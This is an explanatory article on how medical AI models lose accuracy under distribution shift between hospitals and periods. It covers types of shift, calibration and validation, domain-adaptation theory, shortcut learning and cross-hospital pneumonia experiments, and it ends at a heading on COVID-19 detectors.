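# How AI systems cope with changed environments, and how much of human behaviour they can match

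## Distribution shift, accuracy and breadth of behaviour explained

Most AI systems in medicine learn from records of past cases. They pick up patterns specific to the place and period the records come from, and often lose accuracy when used in another place or period. Distribution shift is this difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. The common view is that people adapt better to changed surroundings and can do a far wider range of things.

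Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain and an adjunct professor at Stanford, illustrated the first point with two hospitals. His team can train a model on data from Stanford Hospital, test it on more data from the same hospital, and publish papers showing that it matches human radiologists at spotting certain conditions. When they take the model to an older hospital down the street, with an older machine and a technician who follows a slightly different imaging protocol, its performance drops significantly. A radiologist, Ng said, can "walk down the street to the older hospital and do just fine". That wording comes from Quartz's *AI promised to revolutionize radiology but so far it's failing*, which attributes it to a recent interview. Stempniak's *Artificial intelligence may not upend radiology until 2030s* has "other hospital" instead and attributes the sentence to a Stanford panel on April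 29; the event page, Stanford HAI's *Healthcare's AI Future* (2021), gives the year. Stanford HAI's summary, *Health Care's AI Future*, includes Ng's remarks about the failing model but not the one about the radiologist.

Ng spoke about models from experience, including with his own recent work, but he gave no measurements for the radiologist in any of these accounts. His remark concerns only one task, reading images, so it doesn't address how much of human behaviour AI systems can match.

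### Training data and test data

For a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, x is the input (the pixels, perhaps with the patient's age) and y is the right answer (pneumonia or no pneumonia). Developers gather thousands of pairs of x and y, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers fit. They hold back some pairs as test data and measure accuracy on those, since a model could do well on the training pairs just by memorising them.

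*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) notes that classical machine-learning theory assumes training and test data come from the same distribution. Expecting a good test score to carry over to future patients relies on this assumption. The distribution, P(x, y), describes how often each combination of input and answer occurs. If developers randomly split one hospital's records into training and test sets, the assumption holds because both sets come from the same scanners, staff and years. It may not hold at a nearby hospital. A random split also cannot expose a shortcut, which is a feature, such as the brand of scanner, that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to it elsewhere.

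### Kinds of distribution shift

Probability theory offers two ways to take the joint distribution apart:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Here P(x) is how common each kind of input is, and P(y|x) is the chance of disease given the input. P(y) is the disease rate, and P(x|y) describes what sick and healthy patients look like in the data. Each type of shift is named for which of these changes.

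In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones. A given set of findings carries the same risk in both groups, so a model that had learnt P(y|x) perfectly would still give correct risks. Real models fit less well where they had little training data, and this one had little data on younger patients.

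Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more or less common, but sick patients look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with input x is sick equal the odds in the whole population times a factor that depends only on P(x|y), so when the disease rate changes, every patient's risk changes. Guan and colleagues imagine a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then moved to one where 20% do. The population odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If the model's risk estimates were right at the first hospital, a patient it puts at 10% now has a risk of 20%, and one it puts at 50% has a risk of about 69%.

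In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, and in the pure case P(x) stays fixed. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of the move from the Sepsis-2 definition to Sepsis-3, which replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction. The same chart could count as sepsis under the old definition but not the new one.

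Butler and colleagues class a change of imaging equipment as a fourth type of shift, in which P(y) stays the same but P(x|y) changes, because the same disease produces a different picture on a new scanner. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats scanners and clinical protocols the same way. A new scanner also changes P(x), so it can look like covariate shift, but the two call for different remedies. Engineers can address covariate shift with importance weighting, which gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new hospital's patients. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model for which this fails. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so a given reading no longer indicates the same risk. The hospitals needed to calibrate the measurements instead.

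Pure cases are also the exception in healthcare, where several pieces usually change together, according to Butler and colleagues. One reason is that medical records reflect what doctors do as well as how patients are. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of lactate, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. A model learns to associate the order itself with danger. If the hospital then decides to test more patients routinely, the order means less, and the model's risk estimates become inaccurate. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for changes in what staff record and when, and shows that these changes alter both the inputs and the link from inputs to outcomes.

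### What causes it in hospitals

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues sorted the common causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. The letter's supplement quantifies many of the examples.

A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the data software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, because the two systems stored the same measurements in subtly different ways. Changing the input format fixed the problem. The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes immediately raised or lowered the recorded prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories by more than 20%, even though patients' health had not changed.

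Changes in population and setting include new kinds of patients, new treatments, new diseases and new types of clinic. CC-Cruiser, a system that diagnoses cataracts, was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. Statins, which lower the risk of heart disease, gradually made cardiovascular risk models less accurate.

Changes in behaviour are the least obvious group. After US health authorities introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. Some dermatologists mark the skin around a suspicious mole with a surgical marker, and the ink changed one commercial melanoma detector's specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly identifies as harmless) by up to 40%. The AI system can also cause a change in behaviour if doctors come to rely on it and read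 less carefully.

The letter's main example is a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, a large vendor of medical record software. The University of Michigan Hospital switched it off in April 2020, within weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the committee that made the decision, blame distribution shift, because fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a more cautious account, in which shift could explain the extra alerts, but even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward short of resources. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first COVID-19 wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may well have been right.

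Such changes affect people too. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and older blood tests for it were positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are also positive in many other conditions, and the supplement cites work on the trouble doctors had in adapting. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* observes that many clinicians have experienced distribution shift and respond by working cautiously, while a model can go on making confident errors. *Advances in and the Applicability of Machine Learning-Based Screening* goes further and states that practitioners can adapt subconsciously. If caution is the difference, people's advantage is noticing that something has changed, which is a narrower claim than Ng's. Settling either claim requires tests that give doctors and models the same cases.

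### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a model raises an alarm or stays quiet for each patient. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients for whom it raises the alarm. Specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it stays quiet. A nurse who hears the alarm wants to know something else: how likely is it that this patient is sick? The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on the disease rate p:

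PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Take a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and run the model on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| | 7% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 42 | 12 |
| Missed cases | 28 | 8 |
| False alarms | 93 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 42 of 135, about 31% | 12 of 110, about 11% |

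Staff at the first hospital answer about three alarms for every real case, while staff at the second answer about nine. The model, its sensitivity and its specificity are the same at both hospitals, and the difference is due only to label shift.

*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* followed a system that flags abnormal X-rays at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam, where the disease rate was also lower than in the training data. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set but only 27.9% of the hospital's images. The system's F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, dropped from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at the hospital. If the first score came from images with the training set's rate, and sensitivity and PPV were equal there, the lower rate alone would bring F1 down to about 0.74, or half the drop. The study suggests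 several possible causes for the rest, including a different mix of X-ray machines and the extra clinical information available to the hospital's radiologists. Many of the missed cases were rib or collarbone fractures, which made up only 0.46% of the training examples.

Many models give a risk score and leave the alarm threshold to the hospital. A lower threshold flags more sick patients but also more healthy ones. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare models without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes with an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, which serves mostly poor and uninsured patients. The model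 therefore put about one in eleven of these pairs in the wrong order at the first hospital and about one in four at the second.

AUROC depends on order alone. Halve every predicted risk and it does not move, though every number the doctor sees is now wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes the usual check: sort patients into ten groups by predicted risk, then plot each group's average prediction against the share who had the outcome. A well-calibrated model gives points along the diagonal. Two numbers summarise the plot, as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* sets out. They come from fitting a line on the scale of log-odds:

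log-odds(observed) = α + β · log-odds(predicted)

The intercept α should be 0. If it is below 0, predicted risks are too high overall, and if it is above 0, they are too low. The slope β should be 1. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, and *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* explains that low predicted risks are then too low and high ones too high. With α at 0 and β at 0.5, for instance, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the outcome 75% of the time, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have it 25% of the time.

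The sepsis model that moved from a hospital with 10% prevalence to one with 20% would have a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of about 0.81, the logarithm of 2.25, so adding one constant would fix its calibration. It would still rank patients as well as before. Guan and colleagues report a similar pattern in practice, from a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. Ranking held steady while calibration drifted.

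### Internal, temporal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population as the training data, often by splitting the data at random. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* calls internal validation the minimum requirement. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* calls random splitting methodologically weak because the two parts differ in time and place only by chance.

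Temporal validation tests a model on data from the same place but a different period. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients admitted in 2017–2019. At an alarm threshold of 10% risk, the model made more errors on the later patients than on those from its own period. For every 100 later patients, it missed one more case among the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without.

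Geographic validation tests a model on patients at another site. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* adds domain validation, which uses a very different sort of patient, such as children instead of adults, and gives the general rule that the test is stronger the more the new patients differ from the old. Some authors count all of these, including temporal validation, as external validation. The stricter definition, which matches Ng's story, is a test of a finished model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of tools for gallbladder surgery, found studies that pooled patients from several centres and then split the pool at random, which makes the validation internal however many centres took part.

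Even a proper external test covers only the hospital where it was done. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that no number of good results can prove a model externally valid once and for all, and recommends measuring how performance varies across many places and over time.

### Breadth of behaviour

All of this concerns one task in changing surroundings. Breadth is the range of different things a system can do at human level, which is separate from how well it does any one of them. Human behaviour includes thinking (reasoning, memory, planning and language), learning (from a lesson, a single demonstration or a past mistake), social conduct (such as reading a mood or keeping a promise) and bodily action (from walking on ice to threading a needle).

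A radiologist uses all of these in an ordinary week. She reads scans and works out why one of them does not fit the referral letter. She gets used to a new machine, explains to a frightened patient what will happen next, and steers a biopsy needle into a lump. Ng's model did only the first of these tasks, reading scans. Quartz calls it "a narrowly defined task", and a perfect score on it would not show whether the model could do the others.

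In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, conflated accuracy with breadth of behaviour. According to Quartz, he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists working in the US grew by about 7% between 2015 and 2019. Quartz attributes this to unreliable software, which was a fair part of the reason in those years. But Hinton's forecast also treated reading images as a radiologist's whole job, and even if software had read every image correctly, someone would still have had to do biopsies.

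An average over many tasks can hide the same gap. A system that scores 100 on five tasks and 0 on five others has the same average as one that scores 50 on all ten. The first system has a jagged profile, meaning a mix of very high and very low scores, and it fails completely at any job that needs one of the five tasks it scored 0 on.

A system can also be adaptable without being broad, or the reverse. A pocket calculator works equally well in any hospital, but it only does arithmetic. A general-purpose chatbot will attempt thousands of tasks but may misread an abbreviation that only one ward uses.

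## What theory says about learning from limited data

A hospital's records may cover too few patients, or the patients may all come from one place. Adding patients from the same hospital helps only with the first problem. Classical learning theory addresses that problem by showing that, as the sample grows, a model's error on the sample approaches its true error at that hospital. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the best-known result about the second problem, an upper limit on a model's error at a different hospital.

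### The Ben-David bound

Suppose a model trained at hospital A moves to hospital B. Training picks one rule, h, from the class of rules the model could have learnt, and each rule labels every patient sick or healthy. The bound holds for every rule in the class:

error of h at B ≤ error of h at A + ½ · d(A, B) + λ

The error is the share of patients whom the rule labels wrongly. Developers can measure the error at A on ordinary test data.

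Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of A's images and some fraction of B's. The distance d(A, B) is twice the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs of rules. Measuring disagreement requires no diagnoses, so developers can estimate d from unlabelled images. In practice, they train a classifier to tell A's images from B's, and the better it does, the larger the estimated distance. Differences between the hospitals that don't change any rule's answer don't increase d.

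The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors at A and B that any single rule can achieve.

The proof uses that best joint rule, written h*. Whenever h is wrong about a patient at B, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so h's error at B is at most h*'s error at B plus their disagreement rate there. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate at B exceeds their rate at A by at most ½ · d. At A, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors at A. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors at A and B.

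The full theorem has one more term, because developers estimate d from a finite sample of m unlabelled images per hospital:

4 · √((2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are (the largest number of cases they can label in every possible combination). A linear rule on nine measurements has v = 10. With 10,000 images from each hospital and δ at 5%, the extra term alone is 0.57, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of tossing a coin. With a million images from each, it falls to about 0.07. The term would be larger for a neural network with millions of weights, because its v is far larger. The bound is therefore much more useful for showing what adaptation depends on than for predicting an error rate.

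No quantity of unlabelled images is enough to estimate λ, because it depends on B's diagnoses, which developers often don't have. If λ is large, no rule works well at both hospitals, and training on A alone cannot be expected to give a good rule for B. A popular remedy is to process the images until A's and B's look alike, which shrinks d. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), this can be insufficient when no rule has a low error at both places. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a case in which the processed features match and the error at A is small, but successful adaptation isn't guaranteed. Adaptation can fail, for example, if the processing makes B's healthy patients look like A's sick ones.

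### Why adaptation needs an assumption

B may treat a kind of patient A never had. These patients might all be sick or all be healthy. A's records and B's unlabelled images are the same in either case, so any learning method gives the same answers in both, however much data of this sort it has. In one of the two cases, those answers are wrong for at least half of these patients.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, made this precise for every method that has no labelled cases from the new setting. They examined three assumptions: the inputs in the two settings are similar, some rule in the class has a low error in both, and a given input carries the same risk in both (covariate shift). Covariate shift combined with only one of the other two does not guarantee success. In the example of the unfamiliar patients, some rule works well in both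 settings and nothing contradicts covariate shift, but the inputs are not similar.

The same work undermines importance weighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift. Ben David and colleagues found pairs of problems that look identical in the training data, yet weighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. An engineer with only that data can't tell whether weighting will help or hurt.

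Stronger assumptions do give guarantees, but these can be too weak to be useful. Ben-David's lecture slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012) cover the case of covariate shift plus overlap between the hospitals. Suppose every kind of patient is at least a quarter as common at A as at B. Then a rule's error at B is at most four times its error at A. An error of 2% at A means at most 8% at B, but an error of 25% at A gives a limit of 100%, which holds for any rule. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the error at A is near zero, which is rare for diagnoses from a single image or blood test.

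Developers can need impractical amounts of data even when the training setting and the new one overlap generously. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that in the worst case the required sample grows with the number of possible inputs, even if the developers know a small class of rules that includes a perfect one for the new setting. In the formula on Ben-David's slides, the sample grows with the square root of that number. For black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, with the error and the chance of failure both set at 10%, the formula gives almost 10¹⁵ samples.

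Real X-rays are much less varied than the set of all possible pictures. If overlap and covariate shift hold, and sick and healthy patients form fairly separate clusters with few patients near the boundary, even a simple method that copies the diagnosis of the most similar earlier patient has a theoretical guarantee. The first open question on Ben-David's list is which assumptions make sense in practice, and mathematics can't settle that for a particular pair of hospitals.

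### A shortcut worked through

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many of deep learning's problems to shortcuts. A small example shows how ordinary training produces one without any mistake by the developers.

Half the patients at each of two hospitals have pneumonia. Every image has two cues, lung opacity (a pale patch) and a mark left by the scanner. Opacity agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of images at both hospitals. The mark agrees in 95% at hospital A, perhaps because sicker patients go to one machine, and in 50% at hospital B, where it carries no information about the diagnosis. Each cue is equally reliable for sick and healthy patients, and the two are independent given the diagnosis.

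| Rule | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the mark | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Follow opacity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the mark at A and opacity at B | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

With data from A alone, the rule that minimises error is to follow the mark. The cues disagree in 23 of every 100 images at A, and the mark is right in 19 of those, so a model that used both cues would still follow the mark when they disagree. A million more images from A would only strengthen the evidence for this rule, but at B the model does no better than chance.

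With equal amounts of data from both hospitals, the mark agrees with the diagnosis in only 72.5% of images. The best single rule for using the two cues is then to follow opacity, which is correct in 80% of images at each hospital. But if more than two-thirds of the pooled images come from A, the mark agrees with the diagnosis in over 80% of them, and following the mark is again the best rule.

However, if anything in the image reveals the hospital, a flexible model can learn to use the mark at A and ignore it at B (the table's last row). This model scores better on the pooled test data than one that always follows opacity, so training favours it. At a third hospital, whose images look like A's but whose mark means nothing, its accuracy falls to 50%. Researchers have found shortcuts in real X-ray models.

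The Ben-David bound holds in this example but would not have helped anyone choose a rule. If the class contains only "follow the mark" and "follow opacity", the two rules disagree on 23% of images at A and 50% at B, so half the distance is 27 points. The best joint rule is opacity, with errors of 20% at A and 20% at B, so λ is 40 points. The bound for the mark at B is therefore 5 + 27 + 40 = 72%, against a true error of 50%. For opacity it is 87%, against a true error of 20%. The last two terms are the same for every rule in the class, so the bound is always lowest for the rule with the lowest error at A, which here is the shortcut, "follow the mark".

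More flexible models don't avoid this problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* shows how a nonlinear classifier can separate data from two settings when a linear one cannot, which increases the measured distance between them. Adding the table's third rule to the class lowers λ from 40 to 25 points but raises half the distance from 27 to 50, so the bound gets worse.

Geirhos and colleagues also point to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners. So the difference between Ng's radiologist and his model can't simply be that people are immune to shortcuts. The radiologist has seen images from more than one place and has been taught what a scanner does, and either would give her reason to disregard the mark.

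### What more hospitals can add

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, studied how to use records from data-rich hospitals to build models for rural places that have little data. They assume nothing about how the new place relates to the old ones, except what the old ones reveal. This makes it impossible to guarantee a low error at the new place, so they set a relative goal. They consider only the rules whose error stays within some threshold at every observed hospital, and require the learner to do about as well at the new place as the worst of these rules does there.

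If the threshold in the example is 25%, data from A alone rule out neither rule, and the worse one has an error of 50% at B. Adding data from a hospital where the mark is useless leaves only the opacity rule, which has an error of 20%. Data from a second hospital with the same habits as A would not have eliminated either rule. Variety among hospitals can therefore matter more than the number of patients.

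Dwork and colleagues also worked out how many labelled cases the learner needs. In the worst case, the number grows in proportion to the number of hospitals, k. If the learner is allowed to keep rules that fail at a small share γ of the hospitals, the number grows in proportion to 1/γ instead. With 200 hospitals and γ at 5%, the factor falls from 200 to 20. The guarantee is weaker, though, because some rules that the stricter test would have discarded now pass.

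Their most surprising result is that, in the worst case, a small labelled sample from the new hospital doesn't reduce the data needed from the old ones unless it is large enough to train a model by itself. The scanner example is an easier problem, where a hundred diagnosed images from B would be enough to expose the mark. Experiments are needed to determine whether real hospitals are closer to the easy case or the hard one.

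### Underspecification

In the scanner example, A's data favoured the mark. A different problem arises when the data favour neither cue. Suppose the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of A's images, just as opacity does, and each cue is right half the time when they disagree. A rule that uses only the mark and a rule that uses only opacity then both score 80% at A, and no other rule based on these cues scores higher. At B, where the mark still means nothing, the opacity rule scores 80% and the mark rule 50%, but no test on A's data, however large, can show which rule would do better at B.

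In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. Which one it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights. They trained models repeatedly, changing only such details, and found that versions with matching test scores behaved differently on data unlike the training data, including in medical imaging. So even if one trained model does well at a second hospital, a retrained copy with the same design and test score may do worse there.

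### Stable features and causes

Pneumonia causes opacity, while the mark results from how one hospital assigns its scanners. This suggests building models only on causal relationships, which ought to hold everywhere.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) presents a theorem with three parts. First, a rule that uses unstable features does worse than the ideal in some environment. Second, a rule that uses only causally stable features reaches the ideal in every environment. Third, ordinary training in one environment will use unstable features if there are any to exploit.

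The scanner example supports the third part but raises problems for the other two. Fokoué concludes that the stable rule is the best possible in every environment, but at hospital A the opacity rule makes 20 errors per 100 patients and the mark makes 5. The stable rule is less accurate wherever the shortcut works. The rule that uses the mark only at A relies on an unstable feature, yet it is at least as good as opacity at both hospitals. It would do worse only at another hospital that resembles A but where the mark is meaningless. The argument therefore requires a range of environments that includes such hospitals, which is an assumption about where the model will be used.

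Label shift, a change in how common each outcome is, causes another difficulty. If an opacity on a chest X-ray indicates an 80% risk of pneumonia where half the patients have it, the same opacity indicates a 50% risk where only 20% do. Even a finding that the disease itself causes therefore doesn't give a stable prediction.

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues turned the search for stable features into a training method called invariant risk minimisation. One part of the model extracts features from the image, and a second part turns those features into a prediction. Training minimises total error across several hospitals while requiring the second part to be the best possible one for those features at each hospital separately. In the scanner example, features that record only the mark violate this constraint, because a marked image means a 95% risk at A and 50% at B. Features that record only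 opacity satisfy it, because the risk is 80% at both. The practical version, as Fokoué describes it, replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows when adjusting the second part for one hospital alone would lower that hospital's error.

The method can detect an unstable feature only if the feature's relationship to the diagnosis differs between the training hospitals. If a mark agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of images at both hospitals, the method would treat the mark as stable. If the hospitals differed in disease rate, it would reject opacity itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues formalized this objection in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021). They showed that for linear models, the method can fail unless the training environments outnumber the unstable features, and an X-ray has a great many features. For nonlinear models, it can fail badly unless the new data are similar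 enough to the training data, although it was meant to work without that similarity. Dwork and colleagues cite this as one of several results on settings where such methods cannot fundamentally improve on pooling all the data and training as usual. They also cite experiments by Teterwak and colleagues (2025) in which carefully tuned ordinary training was highly competitive on standard benchmarks.

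None of this shows that causal knowledge is useless for adaptation. It shows that one training method doesn't reliably extract it.

### Must a robust agent know causes?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learnt if it already copes with shifts. An agent here is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal, such as a doctor or a program. Its regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best available one. Shifts are interventions on the variables in its environment, such as fixing a variable at a value, moving it by a constant, or doing either with some probability.

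They proved that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, anyone who knew the decisions of an agent with zero regret under all such shifts could reconstruct the complete causal structure of its environment, meaning which variables influence which, and how strongly, for everything that affects the outcome. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under known shifts.

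The reconstruction works by finding the points at which decisions change. Suppose a doctor always decides correctly, and treatment is worthwhile when a patient's risk of having the disease exceeds 50%. We tell her that a share p of her patients has deliberately been given the disease, and raise p until she starts to treat everyone. If she switches at p = 37.5%, the original risk must have been 20%, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Richens and Everitt's algorithm uses many such tests to recover the causal graph and the probabilities.

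Their example is close to Ng's story. A doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. She can't retrain by making random decisions and watching what happens. To keep making good decisions, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases, how the diseases produce symptoms, and so on. A medical AI with the same ability would need the same knowledge.

How much the theorem establishes about real hospitals depends on its premises. The most demanding is that the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Nobody has shown this of any doctor or model, and a radiologist who manages an older scanner has coped with just a few changes. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still implies some causal knowledge, though less of it. The theorem also doesn't cover some common hospital changes because they aren't naturally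 described as interventions, such as differences in which patients doctors refer or a disease that was not among the original variables.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. This seems unrealistic for hospitals, which often change software or coding rules without considering the model, but the conclusion still holds because coping with unknown shifts is harder and requires at least the same knowledge. The assumption matters more for the converse, since even a perfect causal model is of limited use if the system hasn't been told about a change, such as a new scanner.

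The result also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment that determines its outcome. Reading an X-ray roughly fits this assumption, but choosing a treatment or raising a sepsis alarm that prompts a nurse to act does not. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on these cases, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

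"Robust" also means something different here than in the work on invariance. A model that always follows opacity is equally accurate at A and B, but its regret at A is 15 points because the mark would have done better there. An agent with no regret would use the mark at A and drop it at B. The theorem therefore describes an agent that knows why the mark works at one hospital and can tell when it will stop working, and it doesn't support ignoring unstable features.

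In the theorem, an agent "has learned a causal model" if an observer could reconstruct one from its decisions. An enormous table of correct decisions would qualify, so the theorem doesn't show what goes on inside the agent. For evidence on that, Richens and Everitt point to experiments such as one by Li and colleagues (2022) on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had formed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. Fokoué, by contrast, holds that systems trained only on observations are limited to correlations unless someone supplies causal assumptions.

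Richens and Everitt accept that records of x and y from one hospital cannot generally reveal whether x causes y or y causes x, so such records alone can't produce an agent of the kind they describe. But they note that, in a simple case, unlabelled data from the new setting can in principle reveal the direction. The theorem does not imply that only people can have causal knowledge.

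## Experiments that test a model at hospitals it was not trained on

In a cross-hospital experiment, researchers test a model on new patients from the hospitals it was trained on (the internal score) and on patients from a hospital left out of its training (the external score), then compare the two scores. If they have several datasets, they can repeat the experiment, leaving out a different one each time, so that the result depends less on one unusual hospital.

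Since the model stays the same, any difference between the two scores that is too large to be due to chance must come from the data. But hospitals differ in their images, their patients and how they record who is sick, and one comparison can't show how much each of these contributed.

The experiments also can't show whether doctors would believe a wrong answer or whether nurses would tire of false alarms, because they use stored records and nobody acts on the predictions. When a cross-hospital test uses datasets from different years, its results also reflect changes over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 on its first test images and 0.67 on a larger, more recent set. Possible reasons include vaccination, disease severity and the patients' ages.

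### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test of whether neural networks for radiology work on external data. They rebuilt CheXNet, a well-known pneumonia detector, and used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUROC of each model on each test set.

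| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did clearly worse at the other's hospital than at its own. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so those drops could be due to chance.

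A model can have similar AUROCs at two hospitals and still raise many more false alarms at one of them. To catch 95% of the pneumonia cases at its own hospital, the Mount Sinai model had to flag 57% of the images without pneumonia. To catch 97% of the cases in Indiana, it had to flag 91% of the images without pneumonia, which would make it almost useless for screening.

The model trained on both hospitals did about as well on each hospital's images as the model trained at that hospital alone, but it scored far higher than the others on the pooled test images, with an AUROC of 0.931. The high pooled score is possible because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the pool came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every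 NIH image, regardless of what the lungs look like, therefore correctly orders most pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, and its AUROC was 0.861.

A network can only use this trick if it can tell where an image comes from. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the source hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Hiding the tokens would probably not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

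A model trained and used at a single hospital could also learn this kind of shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images later. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of patients, against 32.8%), so the type of machine was correlated with the diagnosis.

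The experiment doesn't show that scanners caused all of the drop in performance between NIH and Mount Sinai. Most Mount Sinai images were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled them also counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Because the labels meant somewhat different things at the two hospitals, a model trained on one set would score lower on the other even if it used only the lungs in each image.

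### COVID-19 detectors

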